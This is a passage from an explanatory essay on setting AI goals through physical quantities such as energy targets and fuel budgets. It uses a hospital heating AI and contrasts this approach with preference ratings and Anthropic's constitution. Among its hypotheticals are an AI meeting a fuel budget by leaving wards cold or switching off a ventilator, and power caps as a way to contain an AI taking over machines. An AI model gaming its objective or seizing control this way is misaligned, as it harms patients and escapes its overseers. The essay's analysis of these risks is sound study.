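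Other ways of setting an AI's goal can be much harder to inspect. Many developers train models on people's ratings of pairs of answers, so the result depends on who the raters are. Only 29 of the 94 papers that Smart and colleagues read reported the number of raters. A stated boundary is easier to dispute than the combined opinions of an unknown group.

This is an advantage, but a short list of choices can still include very important ones. In the hospital example, moving one boundary lowers the ward temperature by five degrees. The list is also short because physical objectives leave out most of what people care about. A longer list that included pain, privacy and visiting hours would be harder to check, but it would describe a good hospital better.

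Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, takes almost the opposite approach. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) states that the company generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules. It defines good values as "genuine care and ethical motivation" and the practical wisdom to apply them, not as a fixed set of correct values. Tegmark thought people had to answer some of philosophy's hardest questions before handing control to a superintelligence, whereas Anthropic hopes that Claude, like a decent person, can act well without settling them first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that AI will increasingly face new situations where our intuitions are less trustworthy. Anyone can read the constitution, and it names many things that an energy target omits, but checking whether a model has practical wisdom is much harder than measuring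 energy use.

### Physical quantities as limits

A physical quantity can be more useful as a limit than as something to maximize. Heylighen cites the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who held that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within acceptable bounds. A hospital, for example, needs enough oxygen, clean water, wards that are neither too hot nor too cold, and a fuel bill it can pay, but it gains nothing by pushing any of these to an extreme.

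Suppose the managers give the heating AI a budget of 1,100 kWh of fuel a day, including what its suppliers burn. When it is 0 °C outside, that is enough to keep the wards at 20 °C with the heat pump, but not with hot water from the boiler house. The AI could also stay within the budget by leaving the wards at 15 °C or turning the heating off, so the budget can't replace the doctors' requirement. Daly's resource quotas likewise limited a supply without settling how people should use it.

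The fuel budget is itself a value choice. If it were −10 °C outside, the heat pump would need 1,500 kWh of fuel a day to keep the wards at 20 °C, even if it stayed as efficient as before. With only 1,100 kWh, the wards would cool to 12 °C. Someone has to decide whether the AI may exceed its budget to keep patients warm, because physics determines only how much fuel that would take.

Fagan suggests limits on the rate at which any AI system causes physical work in the world and the rate at which it irreversibly processes information. He proposes them as a description of the conditions under which intelligent systems can remain stable alongside others, not as rules for software to enforce. Limits like these could still help people contain an AI trying to take over more and more machines, since it would need power to run them.

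Fagan recognizes that a small action, such as a command that starts a big industrial process, can have large physical effects. His cap on work therefore includes work done downstream as well as the energy the AI itself uses. But harm doesn't always involve much work. An AI that switched off a patient's ventilator would reduce the hospital's energy use, and no cap on power would prevent it from doing so.
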